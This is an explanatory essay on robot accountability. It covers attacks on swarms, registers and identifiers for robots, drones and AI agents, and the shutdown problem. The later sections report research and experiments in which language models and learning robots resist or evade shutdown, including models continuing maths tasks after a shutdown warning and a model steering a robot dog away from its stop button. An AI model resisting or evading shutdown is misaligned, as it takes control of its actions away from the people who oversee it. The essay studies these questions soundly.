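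Opening a swarm to newcomers causes further problems. Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, tested a stricter version of the 2023 rule, which accepted only estimates within 10 points of the average. When four of a swarm's eight initial robots were Byzantine, the average fell towards zero, and the rule then rejected the correct estimates of every non-Byzantine robot that joined. Byzantine robots that instead reported nine points below the average stayed within the limit and lowered the average without losing tokens.

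Zakir and colleagues had the robots vote instead. Each robot uses its own method, hidden from the others, to draw up a list of suspects, and the swarm expels any robot that appears on at least half the lists. Newcomers can't vote until they have contributed a set number of valid estimates, either one or ten in the experiments.

The length of probation made a large difference. In one simulation, twelve sound robots were joined by Byzantine newcomers, and two more arrived each time the swarm expelled a robot. When newcomers could vote after contributing one estimate, they voted out the sound robots and at times made up the entire swarm. When they had to contribute ten estimates first, their share still rose as high as 80 per cent, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when no more arrived. Zakir and colleagues repeated each simulation ten times but ran each setting only once on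 real robots, so the physical evidence is limited.

The voting system mistakenly expelled some sound robots, particularly when the white tiles lay in clusters and readings from sound robots differed widely. The robots could vote on which robots to expel, but not on the rules for expelling them. Zakir and colleagues suggest that people should set those rules and keep the right to pause the swarm or demand a manual review, though they haven't built this part.

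All these systems depend on each robot having only one identity. In a Sybil attack, one machine registers under several identities. In a swarm with twelve working robots, an attacker with twelve false identities would control half the lists and could expel anyone. Probation would slow the attacker, but a single robot with a working sensor could send ten valid estimates under each name. Zakir and colleagues argue that their experiments prevented Sybil attacks by limiting how quickly robots could join. That limit slows an attack, but it doesn't help the swarm recognise that two names belong to one robot. In the 2023 system, a robot with several addresses would also have collected several sets of payments.

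The ledger can count addresses but not robots, so somebody would have to inspect the machines or vouch for them to link each address to one physical machine. Strobel and colleagues suggest that the swarm might do this by voting or vouching, or that the robots' owners might. The swarm could do it only if its members recognised one another, and relying on the owners would mean outside help. A swarm could therefore police itself without a human controller, but only if its members could be told apart.

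### Autonomous, indistinguishable or untraceable

A robot can be distinguishable from its neighbours without being traceable to its owner. An address on a ledger, for example, identifies one robot among many without revealing who owns it. Numbering a laboratory's 24 robots from 1 to 24 has the same effect, because a stranger who finds number 17 can tell it from the others but doesn't know where to return it. If the laboratory instead prints only its own name on every robot, anyone can trace them to the laboratory, but nobody can tell them apart.

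The two kinds of anonymity also cause different problems for someone with a complaint. If a robot from an unnumbered swarm runs over a visitor's foot, the visitor knows which laboratory to blame but not which robot needs repair. When a lone unregistered drone breaks someone's window, that person can point to the drone but may not know who should pay for the damage, which an entry in a register would help establish. Having a pilot doesn't change whether the drone is registered, but it does give the person someone to look for.

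| Machine | Autonomous while it runs? | Indistinguishable from others? | Untraceable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbered driverless taxi | Yes, apart from occasional remote help | No, its number singles it out | No, the number leads to the company |
| Unregistered drone with a pilot | No, the pilot steers it | Only in a group of unmarked drones of the same model | Yes, unless somebody finds the pilot |
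| Laboratory swarm without identifiers | Yes | Yes | No, the laboratory owns every robot in it |
| Unregistered autonomous drone | Yes | Only in a group of unmarked drones of the same model | Yes, and there is no pilot to find |

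## Can a robot be traced to someone who answers for it?

Nobody can collect the price of a broken window from a drone. The householder needs a person or a company to pay, and has to start looking from whatever the drone reveals about itself. It might reveal any of three facts:

- that it is a machine;
- which machine it is;
- whose it is.

People may know which machine they are dealing with without knowing whose it is, as with the laboratory robots numbered from 1 to 24. They may also know only that it is a machine, as when a recorded voice introduces itself as an automated assistant.

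The lawyer Jacob Turner proposes a law of identification that would require AI to reveal that it is a machine. He relates it to the computer scientist Toby Walsh's "Turing Red Flag" law, named after nineteenth-century British rules that had someone walk in front of a motor vehicle waving a flag. Such a law would help a person who can't tell whether a caller is human, but it would do little for a visitor with a robot on his foot, who already knows it is a robot and wants to know whom to complain to.

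The EPSRC, a public body that funds engineering research in Britain, developed five principles of robotics with a group of experts in 2010. The last, which addresses that visitor's problem, is that people should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot. In its commentary, the EPSRC compares cars, whose registered keepers the British state records, with cats and dogs, which had no such register at the time. It prefers the car model for robots because people may want compensation as well as an end to the harm.

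The principles also state that humans are the responsible agents and robots are tools. A register can therefore work without settling whether a machine has goals of its own. If the patrol robot stopped its rounds to map the ventilation shafts, the register would still list the building's owner.

### How tracing works

Tracing a robot takes four steps:

1. Somebody gives the robot an identifier and attaches it as a plate, a chip or a radio signal.
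2. A person who meets the robot reads the identifier.
3. Someone with access looks it up in a register, which links it to a name and address.
4. Someone checks that the identifier really belongs to that robot and that the entry is true.

Andra Keay, head of the industry association Silicon Valley Robotics, proposed the first three in Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020). Robots in public spaces would carry a number plate identifying the robot and the organisation responsible for it, and a database would list owners and operators. A robot vacuum cleaner that never leaves the flat would not need a plate, which is sensible because anyone it harms usually knows whose it is.

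A number plate is cheap, but someone has to be close enough to read it. A radio signal can also identify a drone a hundred metres up, though an owner can switch off a transmitter less noticeably than they can remove a plate. Both are easy to copy. If a courier firm put a rival's number on its delivery robots, complaints about those robots would go to the rival.

Cryptography makes a robot's ID harder to copy. The robot carries a secret key in a sealed chip, and the register holds a matching public key. An inspector's device sends the robot a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the device checks the signature against the public key. Each check uses a new number, so someone who records a reply can't reuse it. But the check proves only that the chip is there. A thief could move the chip to another robot, and a genuine chip may still lead to a false name if nobody checked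 the owner's identity at registration.

### Remote identification of drones

The United States already has a system of this kind for drones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a remote identification rule in 2021 and began enforcing it fully in March 2024. With some exceptions, drones that require registration must broadcast an identifier by radio throughout the flight, using built-in equipment or an add-on module. Owners must register any drone above 250 grams, and lighter ones if they are flown for work.

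| Information | Who can obtain it |
| --- | --- |
| The drone's identifier, position, height and speed | Anyone in range with a suitable phone or receiver |
| The position of the control station, or of the take-off point if the drone uses a module | Anyone in range with a suitable phone or receiver |
| The owner's name and address | The FAA, and police and security agencies that it authorises |

A passer-by can therefore find out where the pilot is standing but not the pilot's name. This protects pilots from strangers who might look up their home address, but not from an angry neighbour who walks across the park. The rule allows a temporary identifier that changes with each flight, which would stop the neighbour from compiling a record of one person's flights. The FAA could still link each identifier to the register.

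Tyler Brennan, who owned a shop for drone racers, argued in court that the rule amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), a federal appeals court upheld the rule, reasoning that pilots generally can't expect privacy about where they fly a drone in the open air. The ruling answers the constitutional objection to the rule as a whole, but it doesn't calm the neighbour.

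For hobbyists, the rule also means buying equipment for aircraft they may have built themselves. But the FAA lets them fly without it in certain approved areas, often the fields of model aircraft clubs, and move one module between several drones. A module used this way shows whose drone is overhead but not which of their drones it is, and that is usually enough for someone with a complaint.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Drones: Actions Needed to Better Support Remote Identification in the National Airspace* (2024) that state and local police knew little about remote identification or how to use it. The FAA was working on a way for police to get registration details directly but had no timetable for releasing it. An officer could therefore have no quick way to find out from a drone's number who had registered it, even if the drone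 complied with every part of the rule.

Auditors would find it harder to measure how many pilots comply. A receiver can't detect a drone that broadcasts nothing, so they would need radar or another sensor to count those drones. The rule partly addresses this by requiring that drones with built-in broadcast equipment be unable to take off when it isn't working, but someone can still build a drone at home and leave off the module. An owner can also register under a false name. And since the usual technical standard makes cryptographic signatures optional, someone with a cheap transmitter could broadcast another drone's number.

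The rule therefore works best on people who would probably have admitted responsibility anyway. It is still useful because most accidents don't involve a determined criminal, and police who detect a drone that isn't broadcasting its ID at least have a reason to suspect it.

### A register of events

A register that lists only owners leaves out much of what a complainant may need to know. Jones (2018) points out in *The Robot Koseki* that a robot, though a single unit, is usually the product of a collective enterprise, with a manufacturer, a programmer, an owner and a user. He suggests that the law might treat robots as "perpetual children" and apply rules like those for parents. Under the American rule he cites, parents must take reasonable care to control a child if they know that they can and that they need to. Jones writes that it is difficult to work out who a robot's parents are.

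His model is the koseki, Japan's system of family registration. A koseki records the events that change a person's legal position within a family, such as birth, adoption, marriage, divorce and death, so it shows how people are connected and when each connection began or ended.

Suppose a landlord buys the patrol robot in May and leases it to a security firm in June. The developer changes its software in July, and in August the robot knocks over a visitor. A register of owners would give the visitor the landlord's name. A register of events would also show who was operating the robot in August and that its software had changed a month earlier. This wouldn't prove that the update caused the accident, but the visitor's lawyer would know whom to ask about it.

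Such a register is harder to maintain because each sale, lease and major repair requires a new entry, and people forget to file them. The owner of a £50 toy is unlikely to do the paperwork when giving it to a nephew, so the effort would be easier to justify for machines that can hurt somebody.

### Codes for humanoid robots

China has started building something similar. A standards committee backed by its industry ministry launched a platform on 22 May 2026 to give humanoid robots individual codes, according to Trivium China's *Humanoid robots get ID cards* (2026). Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes how the 29 characters divide up:

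| Characters | What they identify |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Country |
| 3–6 | Company |
| 7–12 | Product model |
| 13–29 | Individual robot |

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) that more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies had codes by early June, and described a strict rule of "no code, no market access". However, Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) noted that only group standards existed so far, with mandatory national ones in preparation. Chinese group standards come from industry bodies and are voluntary unless something else makes them binding, so the companies were probably not legally required to take part.

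The platform records what happens to a robot as well as its identity. *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (周, 2026) reports that a repairer who replaces a key part must get authorisation, link the code to the robot again and retest it. Before a robot is recycled, its data must be erased and all its links removed. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the standards committee, said such records help after an accident, because without reliable data recorded at the time it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a product defect.

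That is a good argument for records, but owners might object to them because data detailed enough to show that someone misused a household robot may also show when the family gets up, who visits and which rooms they use. A register could hold just the code and the responsible party's name, while the operating data stays on the robot until an investigator has a reason to see it.

A passer-by who scans the code gets the robot's maker, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily. The newspaper also claims that the company's part of the code makes it immediately clear who is responsible. This may be true for a defect, such as an arm falling off. But if a shop stations its humanoid in a narrow doorway and it knocks a customer over, the customer needs the name of the shop, which the 29-character code doesn't include. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character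 ID code* also says that the code doesn't settle who is responsible for what a robot does. It adds that neither the United States nor Europe has an equivalent system for humanoids.

In November the ministry published draft measures that would extend codes to robots of every kind, including industrial ones. The proposed code has a different structure, with separate parts for the manufacturer, product description, serial number and other information. According to 中财网's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026), manufacturers would have to mark each robot in at least three ways before it leaves the factory (in its digital storage, in human-readable form and in machine-readable form), and all three would have to match. They would then have to file the code within 20 working days.

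The draft also limits spare codes, which forgers could use. A manufacturer could normally claim no more codes in a year than three times its previous year's output, and the platform would cancel any not filed by the end of the following January. For robots already sold, manufacturers would file their own serial numbers. IT之家's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见，全品类机器人“一机一码* (2026) notes that the national standard behind the code is voluntary but becomes binding in practice once an official rule cites it. Comments on the draft were due by 5 December. The reported duties fall on manufacturers, so a robot's code could remain accurate without identifying its current owner after a resale.

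Another proposal would combine a code with the kind of disclosure Turner wants. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that on 2 December the ministry announced plans for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Robots would have to identify themselves as robots for as long as they were switched on, and each would need a unique, tamper-proof identifier. The ministry was then asking for comments on whether to develop the standard, so it did not yet bind anyone.

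### Identifiers for software agents

Software agents are harder to label than robots because they have no body to carry a plate, and a user can copy or delete one in a second. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance, such as one conversation with a chatbot, because millions of people may be using the same model for different purposes. A business dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, such as which system it was.

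That still leaves the question of whose agent it is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and another group of colleagues, treats this as a separate task called identity binding, which links an agent or one of its actions to a person or company that the law recognises. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, suggests doing this by extending the existing protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. A user would give the agent a credential showing who had sent it and what it was allowed to do. A shop could then check that a shopping agent had permission to spend its user's money before taking the order.

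Anyone can still write an agent that carries no identifier, so Chan and colleagues considered how businesses that deal with agents could encourage people to adopt identifiers. A bank, for instance, might refuse transactions from agents without them. Websites can also turn away unidentified agents, but pedestrians can't refuse to share the pavement with an unmarked robot. Shops, however, have a reason to accept unidentified agents, because they can make money from the agents' users.

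A robot that runs on a language model might need both kinds of identifier, because its body could keep the same one for ten years while the software directing it changed every month. An investigator would then use the body's identifier to trace a complaint about a loose wheel, and the identifier of the software running at the time to trace one about a strange decision.

### From a name to a stop

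Suppose the patrol robot parks across a fire exit at three in the morning. A tenant scans its code and finds the manufacturer's name, but the manufacturer's office is closed. The police look up the owner, who says a security firm operates the robot and finds them the firm's number. Every entry in the register is correct, but the exit has stayed blocked during the search. The guard who answers can stop the robot only if there is a working connection to it and it responds to the command.

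A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers nine kilometres in the ten minutes it might take to identify the person responsible and call them. If a pilot is steering, the call may persuade the pilot to land. If the drone is autonomous and has lost its radio link, its owner can describe it to the police but cannot order it to land. The legal power to bring a drone down comes from other laws, not from reading its identification number.

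A register can still prevent some harm, because an owner who expects to pay for damage has a reason to maintain the robot's brakes. It is least effective when the owner has disappeared or can't pay. Jones mentions an ancient remedy for such cases, the deodand, under which a court could take an animal or object that had caused harm and sell it to compensate the victim. This could work without an owner's name, as long as someone could catch the robot, and it would give owners of expensive robots a reason to insure them.

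Police don't need a register to catch a robot. In March 2026, two months before China's platform opened, police in Macau took away a humanoid robot that had reportedly startled passers-by.

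## Would a self-directing machine let itself be switched off?

MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, stops whenever its operators stop it. As Thornley (2024) points out in *The shutdown problem*, it has no information that people could shut it down and no means of preventing them. If a machine can predict a shutdown and interfere with it, the outcome depends on what the machine is trying to achieve as well as on its operators. Thornley writes of such machines as "wanting" and "knowing" things, but adds that readers who object can take this to mean that the machines act as if they did. Whether a machine could ever be right to object to a shutdown is a separate, moral question.

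### Staying on as a means to an end

Omohundro and Bostrom, who predicted that capable machines would protect their goals, thought such machines would also try to stay in operation, because a machine that has stopped can do nothing more for its goal, whatever the goal is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Some people have held instead that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to value its own survival.

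Suppose the patrol robot scores 100 for finishing the night's round and nothing if the guard stops it, and expects a stop with probability 0.05. Removing that risk is worth

0.05 × 100 = 5

points to the robot, so by its own scoring it gains from any way of doing so that costs less than 5. It needs no fear of death for this.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the argument into steps:

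1. For a wide range of goals and situations, staying in operation makes a machine more likely to achieve its goal.
2. Machines with those goals are therefore likely to try to stay in operation.
3. They are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

He objects that the second step doesn't follow from the first, because a machine may have several final goals. If the patrol robot scores 100 for finishing its round but 150 for obeying the guard, it does better by stopping when told to. Anyone who predicts resistance has to say which goals the machine has and how much weight it gives each.

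Thorstad is mainly interested in a more extreme claim, that machines would resist shutdown even when carrying on would lead to a catastrophe for humanity. This claim needs another premise, because such a catastrophe would also ruin most of the things a machine might be trying to achieve. Its proponents would have to show that the machine cares very little about human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh it. That is a fair demand of arguments about human extinction, but it doesn't address smaller harms, such as a patrol robot blocking a tenant's fire exit. Thorstad doesn't dispute that some systems resist shutdown in some situations.

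Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to show that a machine is likely to resist shutdown by counting the goals it might learn. Many different reward functions would produce the right behaviour in the situations a machine meets during training, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that it is equally likely to learn any of them. The machine then faces a new situation, where it can either shut down or move on to places it can keep coming back to. Any reward function that favours shutting down can be changed by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of those places. The new function fits the training just as well, but a sufficiently patient machine that follows it will carry on. If there are nine such places, each function that favours shutdown has nine equally likely alternatives that favour carrying on.

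Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, although it has never come across one. In the same way, a machine that has learned to stop on request in many settings may well do so in a new one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It argues that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how that agent will behave. Thorstad accepts the more modest worry that current training gives machines little practice with shutdown requests.

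### What a cooperative machine would do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a machine corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. At the least, such a machine

- tolerates attempts to alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps;
- doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tends to repair safety measures such as a stop button, or at least reports that they are broken;
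- preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new machines it builds.

They then tried to write a scoring rule for a simpler case, a machine with a shutdown button. The rule should make the machine shut down when somebody presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause a press. The machine should otherwise do its ordinary job, and any machines it builds should obey the button too. An obvious approach is to give the machine its usual score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. If the patrol robot's usual score is 100, the result depends on the score for shutting down.

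| Score for shutting down after a press | What the robot gains from |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | Preventing a press |
| 100 | Neither |
| 180 | Causing a press |

The third case is dangerous as well as wasteful, because a robot that couldn't reach its own button might do something harmful to get a person to press it. Setting the two scores equal removes both incentives. But the designer then has to know exactly how well the robot expects to do, and a robot that is indifferent to the button has no reason to repair it if it breaks. Soares and colleagues knew of no rule that met all their conditions.

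They also advise against simply adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. A robot that still gains from misleading people would look for ways to do it that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element.

Goldstein and Robinson choose the third case in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). Their machine's goal is to be shut down, so if it ever escapes human control, it should switch itself off rather than harm anyone. It might manipulate people into pressing the button, but they argue that this danger is not so serious. An owner would still have to keep the button out of the machine's reach to get any work out of it.

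### Learning to avoid the button

A robot can learn to avoid being switched off even if it never plans to. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes a robot that learns by trial and error and sometimes acts at random. If one of its random actions happens to block the stop button, nobody can stop it, so it works for longer and earns more reward. From then on, it may prefer actions that have this effect. Hiding the button from its sensors wouldn't help, because the robot only has to notice which actions lead to longer runs.

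In a small simulated world, a robot earned up to 9,967 points when nobody interrupted it. When a simulated person began pressing the interrupt button only after training had ended, the score fell to 5,655, but the robot did nothing to prevent the interruptions. The problem therefore concerns robots that keep learning while people interrupt them.

A learning machine is interruptible if it doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that lacks this property. The robot earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting one indoors, so it should work outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, outdoor work now earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

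Their solution is to treat the stop as an action that the operator forces on the robot, and not as a feature of the warehouse. Whether this works depends on how the robot updates its estimate of an action's value. Two common methods differ by one term:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the *best* next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is close to 1, Q-learning gives going outside a value of about 1, because it bases that value on the best action there, carrying a box, even if the operator often forces the robot to stop instead. Sarsa includes the forced stops in its average, which gives a value of about 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the long run, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

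The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if people always stop it in some of them. Pressing the button must therefore sometimes have no effect at first, which is a drawback in an emergency, with the chance that it works rising towards certainty. Riedl and Harrison add that designers would have to find out by experiment how slowly that chance must rise. They propose instead a button that halts the robot's body and connects its software to a simulation, where it goes on earning reward. The simulation would have to be very convincing, and if the work were easier there, the robot might learn to seek interruptions.

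Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has given the robot the right reward. An interruptible robot learns to act as if nobody will ever stop it again, so it learns nothing from the stops. If the guard keeps halting the patrol robot at the top of a wet staircase, the robot will keep going back to the stairs.

### The off-switch game

A robot might welcome being stopped if it treated the stop as information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

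Suppose the patrol robot is considering whether to lock a side door. It thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that this is worth +10 to the guard, and of 0.4 that it is worth −8 because somebody still needs to get out. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8.

If it waits and the guard judges correctly, the guard allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

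The robot gains 3.2 by leaving its off switch alone. But guards make mistakes. If the guard errs with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−8) × *e* = 6 − 9.2*e*.

This falls below 2.8 once *e* exceeds 3.2 ÷ 9.2, or about 0.35. So a guard who is wrong more than about a third of the time is worse for the robot's purpose than no guard.

The robot tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes more confident.

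| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain the action is good has nothing to learn from the guard. Waiting is then worth 10 × (1 − *e*), so acting at once is better if there is any chance of error, and the two options tie if the guard is perfect. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion: when people are imperfectly rational, a robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain defers so readily that it isn't much use.

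A robot is sometimes right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The single error rate in the calculation is also too simple. In their model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so a robot has more reason to defer on serious matters.

The harder problem is that the machine has to be uncertain about the right thing. Soares and colleagues describe a machine built to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The machine might be unsure whether stimulants or opiates satisfy people more, and would want to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal.

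The table also suggests that a robot that learns its owner's preferences for years will defer less and less, as in the lower rows. That is harmless if it has learned them correctly, but an off switch is for the cases in which it hasn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot may still have reason to defer, because a person may know something about the situation that it doesn't.

### Thornley's theorem

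Thornley asks which machines would interfere with a shutdown button, without assuming that they aim at what people want. His machine can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions change only the chance of a press, and not what happens after it. He assumes that

- the machine's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available;
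- if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C;
- it prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better;
- it doesn't mind how chances are divided between outcomes to which it is indifferent;
- it plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step;
- it doesn't care in itself whether anyone has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

According to his First Theorem, such a machine will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers to keep running, and will try to cause one if it prefers to shut down. Suppose the chance of a press is 50 per cent if the machine leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. All three actions lead to one of the same two outcomes, so a machine that prefers to keep running chooses the action with a 10 per cent chance of a press.

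The theorem would not apply to a machine with no preference between running and stopping. But the Second Theorem suggests that a machine discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The Third shows that a patient machine will sacrifice something now to influence the button later, and that a more patient machine will sacrifice more. A robot whose goals extend over the coming year might give up an hour's work tonight to avoid a shutdown tomorrow, whereas one whose goals extend only ten minutes ahead wouldn't. This is awkward because patience also makes a machine good at long jobs.

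Thorstad accepts the proof but argues that it leaves out the request to stop. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it than not, but it drops it when he asks. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has asked, and a machine's might too. A request could change a machine's choice in two ways:

- It is evidence. If people urgently want the machine to stop, carrying on is probably more dangerous than it had thought.
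- It can change what the machine cares about. A machine that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent between ignoring a request and obeying it, which contradicts the last of Thornley's assumptions.

Thornley argues that it would be hard to train machines to dislike interfering with their shutdown buttons, and hard in general to make them always do what people want. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". He argues that a machine can likewise fall well short of perfect obedience and still stop when somebody emphatically warns it of a disaster.

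He is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that machines would ignore such a warning. But his first route works only if the machine takes people's judgement seriously, and in the off-switch game a confident machine gives it little weight. His second route works only if training has given the machine some respect for people's wishes, and experiments are needed to find out how reliably training does this.

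### A remedy and its price

As a remedy, Thornley proposes training machines to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. The patrol robot would prefer a good eight-hour night to a bad one, but have no preference between any eight-hour night and any two-hour night. It would then have no reason to spend effort interfering with its button to gain extra hours.

Cullen and colleagues, a group that includes Thornley, tried to train this into simulated agents that collect coins on a grid. By Thorstad's account, they measured two things. Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each possible length. With two lengths, chosen with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

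neutrality = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂),

which is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. The agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that an agent can score perfectly on this kind of usefulness and still waste a great deal. Suppose the patrol robot can check 10 doors in a short round and 40 in a long one. A neutral robot chooses each length half the time and checks 25 doors on average, but it still gets a perfect score because it does as well as possible in each round. If the long round allowed 400 doors, the neutral robot would average 205, about half what an ordinary robot would check. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not paying his taxes.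 He ignores the effect of not paying on his chance of going to jail.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Some of the loss might also be avoidable. If people set the length of the round, the robot has no choice of lengths to be neutral about. But a robot that directs its own work would often need to decide how long to spend on something, and it would incur the full loss. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely machines are to resist shutdown.

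### Tests on language models

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. In each trial, a model worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned it that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

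According to Thorstad's summary, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message included a clear instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the message added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task. It fell to 2 per cent only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

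Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, than when it appeared in the user's message. This is worrying because the system prompt is the natural place for a permanent safety rule. Some models still resisted up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction.

Thorstad thinks we can learn little about catastrophes from these results. They came from a single harmless task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to generalise to every machine, but they are less reassuring for people who use that model.

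Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told the model | How often it complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| Your next request will shut you down | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must comply | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking priority over the task | 100% |
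| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down, after it had already finished the task | 100% |

The 7 per cent makes Gemini look worse than it was, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in unfinished work before the shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful resistance. The last three instructions also produced complete compliance from o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and the researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. They also tried the clarified instructions from the other team's tests, which worked less well than their own.

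The models may also have suspected a test. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply with the basic version, its written reasoning discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Gemini failed less often after advance notice, but its reasoning discussed this question in 89 per cent of those failures.

Language models can also resist shutdown when they control a robot. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model directed a robot dog patrolling a room with a large red shutdown button. The model could see through the dog's camera, and sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown after seeing a person press the button. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but didn't eliminate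 it.

Ten trials show that resistance can happen on a real robot but give only a rough idea of how often, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The stop also depended on software that the model could reach, so the experiment provides little evidence about a robot whose button cuts the power directly.

### Surviving or finishing the job?

Resisting shutdown doesn't establish a motive, though people who read about these experiments may picture a machine that is afraid to die. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which measures how often a small model chooses to keep running, warns that this choice doesn't demonstrate a goal of self-preservation. A machine that wanted to finish its maths problems and one that wanted to survive would both resist in the basic version of the test, so telling them apart requires changing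 the circumstances.

| Change | A machine that wants to finish | A machine that wants to survive | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The order to stop comes after the task | Stops | Resists | All three models that Google DeepMind tested stopped |
| Shutdown becomes permanent | No additional resistance | More resistance | No resistance, but the instructions ranked shutdown first |
| Someone else will finish the task | Stops | Resists | Not part of these experiments |

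The results favour finishing the task as the explanation, though not decisively, because a model with a mild preference for survival and a stronger habit of following instructions would behave the same way. Google DeepMind's researchers accept this, and say only that the test is too sensitive to wording to reveal such a preference.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a different way to detect self-preservation, used by Migliarini and colleagues. They ask a model to decide whether new software should replace old, and tell it either that it is the old software or that it is the new. They count the model as biased towards self-preservation if it invents drawbacks to switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement. This avoids the main problem with the maths test, because there is no unfinished task. But it measures the model's stated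 judgement, not what the model would do to keep running. Other researchers have tested whether models protect *other* models from shutdown, which matters more for stopping a whole group.

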